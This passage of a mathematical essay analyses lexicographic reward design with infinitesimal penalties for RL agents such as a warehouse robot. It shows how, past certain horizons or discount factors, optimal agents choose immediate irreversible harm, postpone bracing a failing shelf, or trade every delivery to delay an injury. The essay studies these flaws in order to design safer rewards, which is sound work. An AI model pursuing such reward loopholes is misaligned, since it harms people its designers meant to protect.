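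For any internal schedule of infinitesimal penalties, however irregular, the horizons at which the running total is below 1 form an internal set. This set contains every standard horizon, because a standard number of infinitesimals adds up to an infinitesimal. By overspill, the total therefore stays below 1 up to some infinite horizon.

A designer may want the stronger guarantee that the total stays below every positive real number. Overspill doesn't apply directly, because the horizons with an infinitesimal total need not form an internal set. Abraham Robinson, who founded the modern theory of infinitesimals, solved this problem, and *Euler's Exponential Series as an Infinite Polynomial* (Fleuriot, 2026) gives a machine-checked version of the argument. Let Tₙ be the total after n steps. For every standard n, the product nTₙ is a standard number times an infinitesimal, so it is less than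 1. The condition "nTₙ is at most 1" defines an internal set, so by overspill it holds up to some infinite horizon. For every infinite n in that range, Tₙ is at most 1/n, which is infinitesimal. The total penalty therefore stays smaller than every positive real gain over all standard horizons and some infinite ones.

With a constant penalty of ε per step, there is no longest horizon N over which the total penalty Nε stays infinitesimal, because if Nε is infinitesimal, so is 2Nε. There is also no shortest horizon at which the total becomes appreciable, because half of an appreciable total is still appreciable. For a specific gain, however, the limit can be exact. If the gain is 1 and 1/ε is a whole number, the longest horizon at which A beats B in the tie-breaking design is 1/ε − 1. A designer who knows the smallest real difference that matters can therefore state a longest admissible episode.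 Protecting every real difference requires choosing N to be an infinitesimal fraction of 1/ε, and there is no longest episode that meets this condition.

The order in which the horizon N and the penalty ε are chosen also matters. If N is chosen first, the designer can set ε to 1/N², and the total is then 1/N, which is infinitesimal. If ε is chosen first, there are always longer horizons at which the penalties add up to a real loss. So with infinitesimal penalties, the designer can do without knowing the episode's length in advance only if that length is standard.

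### Penalties that change during the episode

Suppose that the episode has N = 1/ε steps and that the penalty at step t is ε · c(tε), where c is an ordinary continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1. The number tε is the fraction of the episode that has passed, so c describes how costly each phase is. The total is infinitely close to an integral:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\varepsilon\,c(t\varepsilon)\;\approx\;\int_0^1 c(x)\,dx .$$

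The points 0, ε, 2ε, … cut the interval into N equal pieces, and each penalty is the area of a rectangle with width ε and height c(tε). With a finite number n of rectangles, each of width 1/n, the total area approaches the integral as n grows. By transfer, when n is infinite, the total area differs from the integral by at most an infinitesimal.

Take c(x) = 2x, so that the scuffing worsens steadily from nothing to nearly 2ε a step. The total is

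$$2\varepsilon^{2}\,\bigl(0+1+\cdots+(N-1)\bigr)=\varepsilon^{2}N(N-1)=1-\varepsilon ,$$

and the integral is 1. In the tie-breaking design, A's return is then 1 − (1 − ε) = ε, so A still wins, but only by an infinitesimal. With c(x) = 3x the total is infinitely close to 1.5, and A loses. The integral decides the choice unless it exactly equals the one-off gain, in which case the infinitesimal remainder does.

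The individual penalties need not follow c exactly. If every error is at most ηε for some infinitesimal η, then 1/ε errors add up to at most η, which is harmless. But if the designer underestimates each penalty by ε/10, the estimate of the total is too low by 0.1. The errors must therefore be infinitely small compared with ε, not merely infinitesimal. *A Lost Theorem* (2008), which develops the definite integral with asymptotic methods, cites the Infinite Sum Theorem in Keisler's calculus textbook for a similar approach with infinitesimals.

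Some penalties shrink so quickly that their total stays infinitesimal for much longer than a constant penalty's would. Suppose a robot becomes more careful with practice, and its penalty at step t is ε/(t + 1). Over N steps, the total is ε(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N), which is roughly ε ln N. At N = 1/ε² this is about 2ε ln(1/ε), which is still infinitesimal, whereas a constant penalty of ε would have added up to 1/ε, an infinite loss. The total reaches 1 only when N is of the order of e^(1/ε).

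### Rare violations

When each violation costs the same, only the number of violations matters. If there are k of them in the episode, the total is kε, wherever they fall. Here k may be an infinite whole number, since *Infinitesimal analysis* shows how to count a hyperfinite set by counting the finite sets that represent it. The crossing for a one-off difference of 1 comes when k reaches 1/ε, and the horizon at which this happens depends on how often the agent commits violations:

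- A robot that scuffs a shelf at one step in a hundred reaches the crossing at N = 100/ε.
- A robot that does so only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on commits about √N violations, and reaches it at about N = 1/ε².
- A robot that does so only a standard number of times never reaches it.

In the safety-first design, k is the number of rewarded steps. If the robot earns ε per delivery and makes one delivery every thousand steps, its total task reward equals a harm of 1 after N = 1,000/ε steps.

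A designer could thus allow a horizon far beyond 1/ε, provided that something limits the number of lower-level events. A physical limit, such as a fixed stock of parcels, can do this. Relying on the agent's usual behaviour to limit these events would be risky, because the algorithm optimises that behaviour and a safety-first agent has a strong incentive to increase the number of rewarded steps.

### When the agent can choose the moment

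The one-off choice must be made at the start. Suppose instead that a safety-first robot can break through a barrier at any step. Breaking it incurs a one-time penalty of 1 and opens a shortcut that earns ε at that step and every remaining one. The robot can also leave the barrier alone and earn nothing.

Backward induction solves such problems. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the method for ordinary finite horizons: start at the final stage, where no decisions remain, and work back to the first step, so that each decision takes account of both immediate and future costs. Let V(m) be the best return available with m steps left and the barrier intact. The robot can act now, for a return of mε − 1, or wait:

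$$V(m)=\max\{\,m\varepsilon-1,\;V(m-1)\,\},\qquad V(0)=0 .$$

The solution is V(m) = max(mε − 1, 0). To check it, suppose the formula holds for m − 1. If mε is greater than 1, acting now earns mε − 1, while waiting earns either (m − 1)ε − 1 or 0, both of which are less. If mε is less than 1, acting now has a negative return, and waiting earns 0.

This argument takes infinitely many steps, which is valid because an internal set of whole numbers that contains 1, and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n, contains every whole number of the hyperreal system. The values of m for which the formula holds form such a set. *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses transfer similarly. It embeds decision processes with infinitely many states and actions in hyperfinite ones, and obtains the theorem for the hyperfinite ones "essentially for free" from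 the finite case.

If more than 1/ε steps remain, the robot breaks the barrier at once, because it loses ε for every step it waits. If fewer remain, it never breaks the barrier, because the number of remaining steps only falls. With exactly 1/ε steps left, it is indifferent. So over a horizon longer than 1/ε, the harm comes at the first step, long before the reward that is supposed to justify it has accumulated. A strict lexicographic agent, which compares total harm first and considers the task only if the harms are equal, never breaks the barrier at any horizon.

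Solving the barrier problem for every standard horizon and taking the limit gives the wrong policy for a horizon longer than 1/ε. For every standard n the best policy is to leave the barrier alone, so the limit is to leave it alone for ever, but over the longer horizon the best policy is to interfere with it immediately. Taking the limit does work for some undiscounted problems in economics. *Treating the Future Equally* shows that, in a growth model without discounting, the limit of the finite-horizon solutions is the standard part of the hyperreal optimum, meaning the real-valued path infinitely close to it. The construction in *Limit of the Solutions for the Finite Horizon Problems* (2008) starts from real-valued utility functions and extends them to the hyperreals, so transfer links the standard horizons to the infinite ones. In the barrier problem the reward ε is not a real number to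 begin with, so this argument does not apply.

Backward induction has critics in game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, it implies that two players will betray each other in every round because they would do so in the last, even though both would gain from cooperating. *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon* (2025) treats this and two related games as a "finite horizon paradox", attributes it to the standard number system, and replaces that system with one based on an alternative set theory. The usual doubts about such games concern what the players can expect of each other, so they don't apply to the barrier problem, which has only one agent. The sharp boundary at 1/ε is a better reason for caution, since no real robot could know whether it has slightly more or slightly fewer than that infinite number of steps left.

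### One-off and recurring differences

In each failure so far, the higher-level difference happened once while the lower-level one recurred. The failure disappears if both recur. Suppose that in the tie-breaking design, option A gains 1 and incurs a penalty of ε at every step. Its return is N(1 − ε), which is positive for every N, including 1/ε². Both totals grow in proportion to N, so the penalties remain a fraction ε of the gains however long the episode is.

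A gain smaller than 1 also outweighs the penalties if it is at least some fixed positive real number g at every step and the penalty is at most a fixed real multiple of ε. Each step's net reward is then positive, and by transfer a hyperfinite sum of positive terms is positive. The gain can also come less often. A gain of 1 every million steps outweighs the penalties for those steps, which add up to 1,000,000ε, an infinitesimal.

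In general, k differences of size ε at the lower level outweigh M differences of size 1 at the higher level when kε exceeds M, that is, when there are more than 1/ε lower-level differences for each higher-level one. If both kinds recur at fixed standard rates, k/M is a standard number and never gets that large. If the higher-level difference occurs only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, M is about √N after N steps, and a constant penalty of ε per step outweighs it once N exceeds about 1/ε².

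A one-off gain of 1 averages 1/N per step over N steps. When N is infinite, this average is infinitesimal, so a per-step penalty of ε can match or exceed it. A gain of g at every step averages g over any horizon, which is a positive real number and therefore larger than ε.

Repeated games belong to the recurring kind, because every round has a payoff. *Numerical Asymptotic Results in Game Theory Using Sergeyev's Infinity Computing* (Fiaschi and Cococcioni, 2018) computes the exact outcome of a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which each player meets every other infinitely often. It allows infinite, finite and infinitesimal payoffs, and represents them with Sergeyev's numeral system instead of the hyperreals. If one strategy earns a fixed real amount more than another in every round, infinitesimal differences in the same rounds cannot reverse their ranking.

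Under the safety-first design, harm that must be repeated to keep its benefit is therefore never worthwhile. A robot that must hit a shelf on every trip to save time loses 1 per trip and gains only a standard multiple of ε, provided that each trip takes a standard number of steps. Harm that happens once and brings a lasting benefit, like the broken barrier, becomes worthwhile past the crossing.

The design can be unsafe even where harm is frequent, because the argument depends on the difference between two policies, not on how much harm each does. Suppose that over an episode of N steps, one policy causes M collisions and another causes M + 1, where M may be infinite, and that the second policy also earns ε more at every step. The shared collisions cancel, leaving one extra collision against a gain of Nε, so the second policy scores higher once N exceeds 1/ε. An algorithm that searches over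 many policies may well compare some that differ in this way.

### Three levels

The same calculation works for a reward of the form a + bε + cε². For a warehouse robot, a might score harm, b deliveries and c battery use, in order of priority. Each step that saves power adds ε², so N such steps add Nε². That total outweighs the reward of ε for a single delivery once N exceeds 1/ε, and the penalty of 1 for a single harm once N exceeds 1/ε².

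At N = 1/ε, recurring deliveries also add up to as much as a single harm. Both neighbouring pairs of levels cross at the same horizon because each pair has the ratio ε. If the designer values saved power at ε³ instead, it matches a single delivery only at N = 1/ε², while deliveries still match a single harm at N = 1/ε. Adding a third level at ε² causes no problem as long as Nε is infinitesimal, since N rewards of ε² then add up to an infinitesimal fraction of ε.

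## Does discounting keep the total infinitesimal?

Discounting keeps the total of an endless constant reward finite. It also keeps a total of infinitesimal penalties infinitesimal, provided the discount factor γ is a standard number below 1. If γ is infinitely close to 1, the penalties can still add up to a loss that is not infinitesimal, or even to an infinite one.

For a finite number n of steps, a constant penalty ε has the discounted total ε(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). By transfer, the formula also holds for a hyperfinite horizon N:

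$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\varepsilon\gamma^{t}=\varepsilon\,\frac{1-\gamma^{N}}{1-\gamma}<\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.99, the total is less than 100ε for any N. In the one-off choice, option A therefore returns more than 1 − 100ε under the tie-breaking design and less than −1 + 100ε under the safety-first design. Both intended rankings hold even at N = 1/ε², where the undiscounted total was infinite.

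These totals converge to ε/(1 − γ) when N runs through all the hyperreal whole numbers, although they have no limit over the standard steps alone. With γ = 0.9, for example, the total is within ε² of its limit once N exceeds about 9.5 ln(10/ε).

Discounting can also describe an episode of uncertain length. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) recall that if an episode has probability 1 − γ of ending after each step, its average undiscounted total equals the discounted total of an endless episode. With γ = 0.99, such an episode lasts 100 steps on average. A standard γ gives a standard expected length, so the expected total penalty stays infinitesimal.

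### Discount factors infinitely close to 1

Designers often want γ close to 1 so that the agent takes the distant future into account. In the extreme case γ = 1 − δ, where δ is infinitesimal. The total over an unlimited horizon is then ε/δ, which can have any order of magnitude:

$$\delta=\sqrt{\varepsilon}:\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}=\sqrt{\varepsilon},\qquad \delta=\frac{\varepsilon}{3}:\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}=3,\qquad \delta=\varepsilon^{2}:\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

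A constant penalty has the same totals without discounting over 1/√ε, 3/ε and 1/ε² steps, because 1/δ now plays the part of N.

If the episode also has a last step N, the total is

$$T(N)=\varepsilon\,\frac{1-(1-\delta)^{N}}{\delta}.$$

When Nδ is infinitesimal, (1 − δ)ᴺ lies between 1 − Nδ and 1 − Nδ + (Nδ)²/2. The total then differs from Nε by only an infinitesimal fraction, because the episode ends before discounting has much effect. When Nδ is infinite, (1 − δ)ᴺ is infinitesimal, and the total differs from ε/δ by only an infinitesimal fraction.

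Between these cases, (1 − δ)ᴺ is infinitely close to e^(−Nδ). Jaffuel and Oliu-Barton (2013) use the corresponding limit for games in *Occupation measures arising in finite stochastic games*. As the discount rate λ tends to 0, the share of the total weight on the first t/λ stages tends to 1 − e^(−t). About 63 per cent of the weight therefore falls on the first 1/δ steps, and about 95 per cent on the first 3/δ.

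The penalties can outweigh a one-off gain of 1 only if δ is smaller than ε. With δ = ε/2, they exceed the gain at about N = 1.39/ε, somewhat later than the 1/ε without discounting. With δ = ε, the total is 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, so A stays ahead at every horizon, though its lead becomes infinitesimal once Nε is infinite. If δ is larger than ε, A's lead never falls below 1 − ε/δ.

The barrier problem has the same threshold. If the safety-first robot breaks the barrier at step t of an unlimited episode, its return is

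$$(1-\delta)^{t}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}-1\right).$$

If δ is smaller than ε, the return from breaking the barrier is positive and largest at t = 0, so the robot breaks it immediately. If δ is larger than ε, the return is negative at every step, so the robot never breaks it.

### The order of limits

A designer who uses only real numbers faces the same choice in the form of an order of limits. Let the lower-level amount be a small real number p, so that its total over an endless episode is p/(1 − γ). With p = 0.001, the one-off choice comes out as follows:

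| γ | Total of the small amounts | Tie-breaking: A returns | Safety-first: A returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.9, A wins as intended | −0.9, B wins as intended |
| 0.999 | 1 | 0, tie | 0, tie |
| 0.9999 | 10 | −9, B wins | 9, A wins |

The limit of the total depends on how p tends to 0 and γ tends to 1. If p tends to 0 first, with γ fixed, the total tends to 0 and stays there when γ then tends to 1, so the intended ranking holds. If γ tends to 1 first, with p fixed, the total grows without bound. The ranking is then wrong for every positive p, so making p smaller afterwards doesn't correct it. If p and γ change together so that p is always 2(1 − γ), the total stays at 2.

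If the penalties p₁, p₂, p₃, … represent ε and the numbers 1 − γ₁, 1 − γ₂, 1 − γ₃, … represent δ, then the sequence of their ratios represents ε/δ, so the size of ε/δ depends on how fast the penalties shrink relative to 1 − γ. An infinitesimal ratio gives the same ranking as letting the penalty tend to 0 first, and an infinite ratio gives the same ranking as letting γ tend to 1 first.

Small probabilities behave in the same way. Jaffuel and Oliu-Barton consider a system that switches between two states with probability λᵃ at each step, where λ is 1 − γ. As λ tends to 0, the discounted share of time in the starting state tends to 1/2 if a is less than 1, to 2/3 if a equals 1, and to 1 if a is greater than 1. When a is less than 1, the system switches many times before discounting matters, and when a is greater than 1, it probably doesn't switch before then. If the other state were hazardous,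 the agent's discounted exposure would tend to 1/2, 1/3 or 0 respectively, even though the chance of switching at any one step tends to 0 for every positive a. Mathematicians call such problems singularly perturbed. *Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes* (2016) discusses decision processes in which a discontinuity can arise as a small parameter approaches a critical value.

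### Blackwell optimality

Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, treated the undiscounted problem as a limiting case of discounted ones. A policy is now called Blackwell-optimal if it has the highest discounted value for every discount factor γ between some threshold and 1, so the designer need not pick a single γ. Every decision process with finitely many states and actions has such a policy.

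Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) outline the proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. A policy's value solves a system of linear equations with γ in the coefficients, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is zero at only finitely many values of γ unless the policies tie for every γ. Only finitely many policies assign one fixed action to each state, so there is some value of γ below 1 after which no two of them change order. A policy that is best just above that value stays best as γ approaches 1.

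In the one-off choice with a real penalty p, A's value under the tie-breaking design is 1 − p/(1 − γ), which is zero at γ = 1 − p. B is best for any larger γ, so B is Blackwell-optimal for every positive real p, however small. Under the safety-first design, the harmful option A is Blackwell-optimal for every positive real task reward. Blackwell optimality fixes the small amount before letting γ tend to 1, and taking the limits in that order lets the small amount outweigh the one meant to take priority.

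With infinitesimals, "for every γ close enough to 1" is ambiguous, because γ could range over standard values only or over all hyperreal values. For a given number of states and actions, the existence of a Blackwell-optimal policy is a first-order statement about rewards and probabilities, so it transfers to hyperreal rewards. But the threshold above which the policy is optimal may be infinitely close to 1. Under the tie-breaking design with a penalty of ε, the threshold is 1 − ε. A is best at every standard γ, while B is best at every hyperreal γ between 1 − ε and 1. The transferred definition therefore selects B, and the designer gets the intended policy, A, only by restricting γ to standard values.

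Grand-Clément and Petrik also introduce the Blackwell discount factor, a value of γ above which every policy with the best discounted value is Blackwell-optimal. They derive an upper bound on it for problems with rational rewards and probabilities, so ordinary software for discounted problems can find Blackwell-optimal policies. For the one-off choice, the factor is 1 − p, and a designer who wants to keep the priority has to keep γ below it.

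### Which comparisons flip

For small δ, the value of a policy splits into three parts:

$$V=\frac{g}{\delta}+h+e(\delta).$$

Here g is the gain, the long-run average reward per step. The bias h is the extra total reward the policy collects compared with earning g at every step. The remainder e(δ) tends to 0 as δ does. Dewanto and Gallagher trace this form to Blackwell's paper, and they trace the full series, which has terms in higher powers of δ, to Veinott's 1969 work. They cite Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes for many of the related results.

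In the one-off choice with a real penalty p, A has a gain of −p and a bias of 1, so its discounted value is again 1 − p/δ. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that γ = 0.99 multiplies the average reward by 100. The rest of the discounted value matters much less. According to *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (2023), V differs from g/δ by at most the span of the bias, which is the gap between the bias's highest and lowest values over all states.

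Now apply the split to the tie-breaking reward r − cε. Suppose that the task rewards, safety costs and probabilities are real numbers, that there are finitely many states, and that δ is infinitesimal. If the task rewards have gain g_r and bias h_r, and the safety costs have gain g_c and bias h_c, the leading terms are

$$\frac{g_r}{\delta}\;+\;h_r\;-\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}\,g_c\;-\;\varepsilon h_c .$$

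A real difference in average task reward decides the comparison, because it is of order 1/δ and everything else is infinitely smaller. If the average task rewards are equal, the result depends on the size of δ relative to ε. When δ is an infinitesimal fraction of ε, the ratio ε/δ is infinite, so a difference in average penalty outweighs any real difference in the task's bias. When ε is an infinitesimal fraction of δ, the task's bias outweighs the average penalty, as the designer intended.

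For example, suppose two routes through the warehouse both yield one delivery every ten steps forever. The reckless route yields one extra delivery at the start but scuffs a shelf every ten steps, with a penalty of ε each time. Its advantage over the careful route is about 1 − ε/(10δ). If δ = √ε, this is 1 − √ε/10, so the reckless route scores higher. But if δ = ε², it is about 1 − 1/(10ε), which is negative, so the careful route scores higher even though the design puts deliveries first.

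The safety-first design swaps the roles of task and harm. When two policies cause the same average harm, a difference in average task reward outranks a difference in the harm's bias if δ is an infinitesimal fraction of ε. A single harm, however serious, adds nothing to a long-run average, so it affects only the bias, and a higher average task reward can still outrank it.

Veinott used the series to rank policies by gain first, then by bias when gains are equal, and then by each further term in turn. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) defines each further term as the bias obtained by using the negative of the previous term as the reward. A policy that is optimal at every stage of this ranking is Blackwell-optimal. So as γ approaches 1, the discounted total has a lexicographic order with levels of size 1/δ, 1, δ, δ² and so on, even when the reward has only one level.

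The two orders can also conflict in later terms of the series. For instance, delivering a parcel one step later changes neither the gain nor the bias but lowers the value by about δ. An average penalty, of size ε/δ, outranks that delay unless ε is much smaller than δ². More generally, a task difference of size δⁿ outranks an average penalty only if ε is much smaller than δⁿ⁺¹. Dewanto and Gallagher report that, for a problem with S states, terms beyond δˢ are never needed to identify the Blackwell-optimal policies. Making ε an infinitesimal fraction of δˢ⁺¹ is therefore enough to protect every task difference in the series, but the choice of ε then depends on S.

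### Hyperbolic discounting

Dewanto and Gallagher mention several other ways to discount but set them aside, partly because they do not allow this split. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its face value, where k is a positive real number. Comparing the sum with an integral shows that the total of a constant penalty lies between

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{k}\ln(1+kN)\quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\varepsilon}{k}\ln(1+kN)+\varepsilon .$$

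This total reaches 1 only when N is near e^(k/ε)/k. It is still infinitesimal at N = 1/ε², or at any other standard power of 1/ε. The arithmetic is the same as for the robot whose scuffing diminished with practice, except that here the penalties stay constant and their weights fall.

With real numbers, this protection depends heavily on k. If p = 0.001 and k = 1, the crossing comes after about e¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, far longer than any real episode. With the same p and k = 0.01, so that a reward 100 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one, the crossing comes after about 2.2 million steps, which a fast simulation can reach.

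Hyperbolic weights can arise from ignorance about when the episode will end. Suppose that the episode ends at a constant rate s, so it lasts beyond time t with probability e^(−st), and that the designer does not know s. If s is exponentially distributed with mean k, averaging over s gives a survival probability of exactly 1/(1 + kt). Each possible value of s gives a finite expected length, but the average of these lengths is infinite. Ord gives a similar case in which the rate is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and some maximum, and the expected duration is of the order of ln ω. The expected number of penalties would then be infinite, but with ε = 1/ω the expected total penalty would be of the order of (ln ω)/ω, which is infinitesimal.

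For any real-valued weights, the answer depends on whether they have a finite sum. The weights 1/(t² + t), also on Dewanto and Gallagher's list, add up to less than 1 from t = 1 onwards, so a constant penalty of ε never totals more than ε. If the weights have no finite sum, by transfer their hyperfinite totals eventually exceed every hyperreal, including 1/ε, so a crossing exists.

### Averages instead of totals

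Dividing the total by the length of the episode also keeps the numbers small. Under the tie-breaking design, A's average is (1 − Nε)/N = 1/N − ε, and B's is 0. Dividing both totals by the same positive number cannot change which is larger, so the crossing stays at N = 1/ε. Averaging can change a ranking only when the policies lead to episodes of different lengths. For example, a policy that earns 2 over four steps has a higher total but a lower average than one that earns 1 in a single step.

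The long-run average, in which N tends to infinity, is more of a problem because it ignores any return that a policy gathers in finite time, as Grand-Clément and Petrik note. With a real amount p, A's average under the tie-breaking design tends to −p, and the one-off gain no longer counts. Under the safety-first design, A's average tends to p, so the harm no longer counts and the agent prefers A.

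Ord compares the ordinary average to a dark filter on a camera because it hides the difference between the streams 1, 1, 1, … and 0, 1, 1, … Their hyperreal averages differ, at 1 and 1 − 1/ω. But if the designer rounds the averages in the one-off choice to the nearest real number, A and B both score 0 at every infinite horizon, and neither the gain nor the penalty affects the choice.

Dewanto and Gallagher describe a similar loss of information in tasks that end. The usual model adds a final state in which the agent stays forever and earns nothing, so every policy has a long-run average reward of zero. Policies must therefore be ranked by their bias, which in this case equals the total reward. Sladký, in *On the Set of Optimal Controls for Markov Chains with Rewards*, proves that the refined versions of the average criterion are equivalent to the refined discounted ones. Switching from discounting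 to refined averages therefore leaves the conflict between the two lexicographic orders unchanged.

### The incentive to postpone harm

A standard γ also makes distant harm count for very little. With γ = 0.99, a harm of 1 counts for about 0.37 if it happens 100 steps from now. By Dewanto and Gallagher's formula for cutting off a discounted sum, all the harm from step 917 onwards changes the return by less than 0.01, even if the agent does a harm of 1 at each of those steps.

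An agent can therefore gain by delaying harm instead of preventing it. Suppose a shelf in the warehouse will collapse at step 100, with a safety penalty of 1. The robot can brace it now, but doing so incurs a safety penalty of 0.5. Without discounting, it braces the shelf. With γ = 0.99, it lets the shelf collapse, because the discounted penalty for the collapse is about 0.37, which is less than 0.5. If it can brace the shelf at any time before the collapse, the best plan is to wait until step 99, when the discounted penalty for bracing is only about 0.18. In practice, that may be the worst time to brace it if the estimate of when the shelf will fail is at all uncertain.

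*Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) analyses a closely related problem with rewards. An agent can stay put and earn a small reward x at every step, or travel for H steps to a place that gives a reward of 1 at every step. It stays if x is greater than γᴴ. Reversing the signs turns this into a problem about precautions. The agent can take a precaution that incurs a small penalty x at every step forever, or incur no penalty for H steps and then suffer a harm of 1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000, γᴴ is about 0.00004, so the agent accepts the endless harm rather than a precaution with a penalty of 0.0001 per step.

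Ranking safety above the task does not help in these examples, because both costs are at the safety level. The ranking can even make the behaviour stranger. Suppose a safety-first robot can't avoid a harm of 1 at step 10, but can delay it to step 11 by giving up all its deliveries. The robot will give them up, because the delay improves its return by about 0.009, a positive real number, while all the deliveries together are worth at most 100ε, which is infinitesimal.

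If harm can occur at infinite steps, discounting can reverse the priority of avoiding harm over earning task reward. A harm of 1 at step t counts for less than a single immediate task reward of ε once γᵗ is smaller than ε. With γ = 0.99, this happens at about t = 100 ln(1/ε), which is infinite but far smaller than 1/ε. So a standard γ prevents task rewards from adding up to outweigh harm at the start of the episode, but it lets even one immediate task reward outweigh harm that comes late enough. This cannot happen in an episode with only standard steps, because γᵗ is then always a positive real number and therefore larger than ε.

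Whether it is a mistake to discount harm depends on the reason for discounting. If γ = 0.99 represents a real 1 per cent chance that the episode ends after each step, a harm planned for step 100 has only a 37 per cent chance of happening, so it is correct to count it at 0.37. Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish this from artificial discounting, which a designer adds to keep the sums bounded or to help the algorithm converge. Under artificial discounting, the harm still happens in full. Nakamura (2025), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, raises a corresponding objection in economics, where discounting favours the present generation over later ones, which is hard to justify as fair. The objection seems at least as strong when the harm is injury to people, because an injury is just as bad for the person if it happens later.

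The matrix-valued discounts of Shakerinava and colleagues would let a designer discount the task but not harm. That would remove the incentive to delay harm, but harm that recurs throughout an endless episode would then have no finite total.

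## Does a separate total for each level prevent the crossing?

Separate totals prevent the crossing as long as the designer never merges them. Every crossing described so far arose because the agent added task rewards and safety penalties into a single number. Per-level aggregation keeps one total for each level of priority and compares the totals only at the end of the episode, in lexicographic order, starting with the highest priority. A lower-level total can then grow without limit and still affect the comparison only when all the higher-level totals are tied. But the totals within one level can still be infinite, and the designer has to choose how to add up the harm.

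### Why a lower total never carries over

Pairs add entry by entry, so the first entry of a sum depends only on the first entries of its terms. This is like adding pounds and pence in separate columns and never converting 100 pence into a pound. In hyperreal addition, however, 1/ε lower-level units add up to one higher-level unit.

In the one-off choice, option B's totals are (0, 0) in both designs. In the tie-breaking design, option A's totals after N steps are (1, −N), so A ranks higher at every horizon. In the safety-first design, A's totals are (−1, N), so B ranks higher at every horizon. At N = 3/ε, the single hyperreal totals were −2 and 2, which reversed both rankings, but the pairs keep the intended order. The tie-breaking design may now favor deliveries more strongly than some designers want, since a single delivery outweighs even an infinite number of scuffs.

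The function that turns (a, b) into a + bε respects addition, and it preserves the order when a and b are real. The order can fail in two ways once the entries may be other hyperreals:

- If b can be as large as 1/ε, the lower level can win. The pair (1, −2/ε) ranks above (0, 0), but the corresponding number is 1 − 2 = −1.
- If a can be infinitesimal, the higher level can become too small. The pair (−ε², 1) ranks below (0, 0), but the corresponding number is ε − ε², which is positive.

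Under discounting, an infinitesimal a failed because a harm at a late enough infinite step counted for less than one immediate task reward. With separate totals, the same harm makes the safety total negative, so it outranks the task reward however late it comes.

### Hausner's theorem

Separate totals are more than a bookkeeping device, because one can derive them from assumptions about preference. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded modern expected utility theory in the 1940s, considered preferences between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. They used four axioms:

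- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if p is at least as good as q, and q as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.
- **Continuity:** if q ranks between p and r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when they rank lotteries by the average of some real-valued utility. Hausner proved in 1954 that without Continuity, preferences still rank lotteries by average utility, but the utilities are vectors compared in lexicographic order.

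Continuity is the axiom that rules out strict priority. Let p be a day with many deliveries, q a day with none, and r a fatal accident. Continuity requires some gamble between p and r to be exactly as good as q. A designer who puts safety first prefers q to any gamble with a positive chance of r. If that chance is zero, the gamble is just p, which the designer prefers to q. So no gamble between p and r is exactly as good as q.

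Hausner's theorem also determines how much freedom remains in choosing the vectors. Two vector utilities u and u′ represent the same preferences exactly when u′ = Au + b, where b is a fixed vector and A is a lower triangular matrix with positive diagonal entries. For two levels,

$$A=\begin{pmatrix} a_{11} & 0\\ a_{21} & a_{22}\end{pmatrix},\qquad Au=\bigl(a_{11}u_1,\; a_{21}u_1+a_{22}u_2\bigr).$$

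The zero in the upper right corner stops the second level from affecting the first. With any other number there, a large enough u₂ would change the first entry and reverse the ranking. This is the same carrying over from the second level to the first that produces a crossing. The lower left entry can be any number, because the second entries matter only when the first entries are equal, and then a₂₁u₁ is the same on both sides of the comparison.

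### From outcomes to episodes

Shakerinava and colleagues extend Hausner's theorem to sequences of events, such as everything that happens to a robot during an episode. They add an axiom called Memorylessness, which requires that after any event, the agent either ranks the possible continuations as it would have without the event or is indifferent between all of them. In the second case the event is terminal, since nothing after it matters.

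If e·τ is the event e followed by the sequence τ, the axioms give a recursion for the utility:

$$u(e\cdot\tau)=r(e)+\Gamma(e)\,u(\tau).$$

Here r(e) is a vector of rewards and Γ(e) is a matrix that replaces the discount factor. If e is not terminal, u(τ) and u(e·τ) rank the continuations τ the same way. Hausner's result then implies that u(e·τ) is u(τ) multiplied by a lower triangular matrix, Γ(e), plus a fixed vector, r(e). If e is terminal, Γ(e) is the zero matrix.

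Each diagonal entry of Γ is the discount factor for one level, and the entries can differ. A further axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference, requires every level to use the same γ. A designer who wants to discount deliveries but not injuries has to reject that axiom.

The axioms as stated don't guarantee the theorem's conclusion that the number of levels is finite. Suppose there is only one kind of event, and each further repetition is infinitely better than all the earlier ones together. To compare two lotteries, the agent finds the greatest length at which their chances differ and prefers the lottery more likely to reach it. Putting one more event in front of both lotteries shifts every length by one and leaves the ranking unchanged, so Memorylessness holds. Completeness, Transitivity and Independence hold too, but no finite number of levels can represent these preferences. *A Study of Lexicographic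 Expected Utility*, which gives a direct derivation of Hausner's theorem, treats the finite-dimensional case separately. The problem does not affect the safety-first design, where a further assumption fixes the number of levels at two.

### The Safety First axiom

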